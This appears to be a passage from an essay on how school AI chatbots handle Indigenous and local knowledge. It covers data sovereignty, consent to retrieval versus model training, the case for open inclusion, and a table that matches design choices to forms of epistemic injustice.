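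Karaitiana Taiuru, an independent expert on Indigenous data sovereignty, told Mongabay that non-Indigenous engineers who write such frameworks practise a form of digital colonialism. He also objected to comparing the two principles as equivalents, because their specific content gets lost. This second objection is hard to apply consistently, since the CARE principles also generalise across many peoples, though Indigenous people wrote those for their own use. Ray and Ray accept part of the criticism and say their proposals remain theoretical until communities have validated, criticised or refined them.

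Taiuru fears that communities that do not speak up about AI "will be left behind", so he does not favour staying out of it altogether. He wants communities to decide which data AI may use and which it should never use. Refusal in this sense applies to particular knowledge and particular users, so a community can refuse one company while building a tool of its own.

### The case for open inclusion

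Closed collections do not help people who do not know they exist. Teresa's inland cousin will not apply for access to the record sheets, and the Akan granddaughter will not look for a licensed collection on the *okra*. Both will ask an ordinary chatbot, and if everyone who understands these ideas withholds them, its default answer will not change. Members of a community who have moved away or lost contact with their elders may therefore lose the most when the community refuses to share its knowledge.

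Withholding accurate material also leaves learners more dependent on people with fewer scruples. Some people sell fake Anishinaabemowin books without permission, and a learner with no good source is more likely to buy one. Some knowledge also does more good the more widely people share it; Flint's residents, for example, wanted the whole country to know about their water.

Who gives consent also matters, because members of a community disagree. An elder who refuses on everyone's behalf may silence a daughter who wants to publish. "Authority to control" helps only if people inside the community can question how its representatives use that authority. These are strong arguments for making material available, but they do not show that a company may take it without consent. Flint's residents chose to speak, but someone who tells a reporter about her water has not agreed to publish the location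 of her family's fishing grounds.

A school can delete a document from a retrieval collection, and the chatbot will stop using it. Once a developer has trained a model on the document, removing what the model learned is much harder, and nobody can recall copies of the model that others have downloaded. Because consent to training is close to permanent, it makes sense for a community that is unsure to begin with retrieval, where it can withdraw consent later. Waiting also carries a risk, though, because an elder may die before anyone records her account.

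A chatbot can sometimes tell students that knowledge exists without revealing it. The answer "Fishing families on this coast date the season by a local wind, and the cooperative can tell you more" would be enough to prompt the cousin to ask her aunt. The families would still have to agree to this answer, but it would disclose very little. It would not satisfy a student who has nobody to ask, so communities that want to reach such students will have to publish more.

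### What each design can repair

The designs address different injustices, so a school that chooses the wrong design may spend a lot of money on a problem it does not have.

| Design | Injustice it can address | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a community's collection | Hermeneutical injustice, when outsiders lack a concept that the community has | The software may not find the right passage, or may separate it from its context |
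| A model for a local language | Access injustice, when answers are worse in that language | It may still write from an outsider's point of view |
| Answers in several frameworks | Erasure, when default answers displace local concepts | It can make a checkable fact look like an opinion |
| Coverage notices | Credibility excess, and the testimonial injustice that may follow from it | People may not read them |
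| Design led by the community | Misportrayal, and the use of knowledge without consent | A few people may speak for everyone |

Retrieval and community-led design are the best-supported approaches, with evidence from course chatbots, the Hawaiian programme and Queerbot. Giving answers in several frameworks and using coverage notices are still mainly proposals, though a school could try a notice next week at almost no cost.

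None of these designs addresses contributory injustice when the person who refuses the concept also gives the marks. Suppose that Teresa's chatbot retrieves her aunt's account, explains the wind in both languages and warns that the textbook's data come from a colder coast. She writes all this in her exam. The examiner understands every word but gives her no marks, because he refuses to consider any answer but a month. He already has the information and the concept, so better software wouldn't help. Kay and colleagues concede that even participation may be ineffective, or impossible, against such wilful ignorance, and call for more radical change in the system. Here, that would mean a different mark scheme and a right of appeal to someone other than the examiner.
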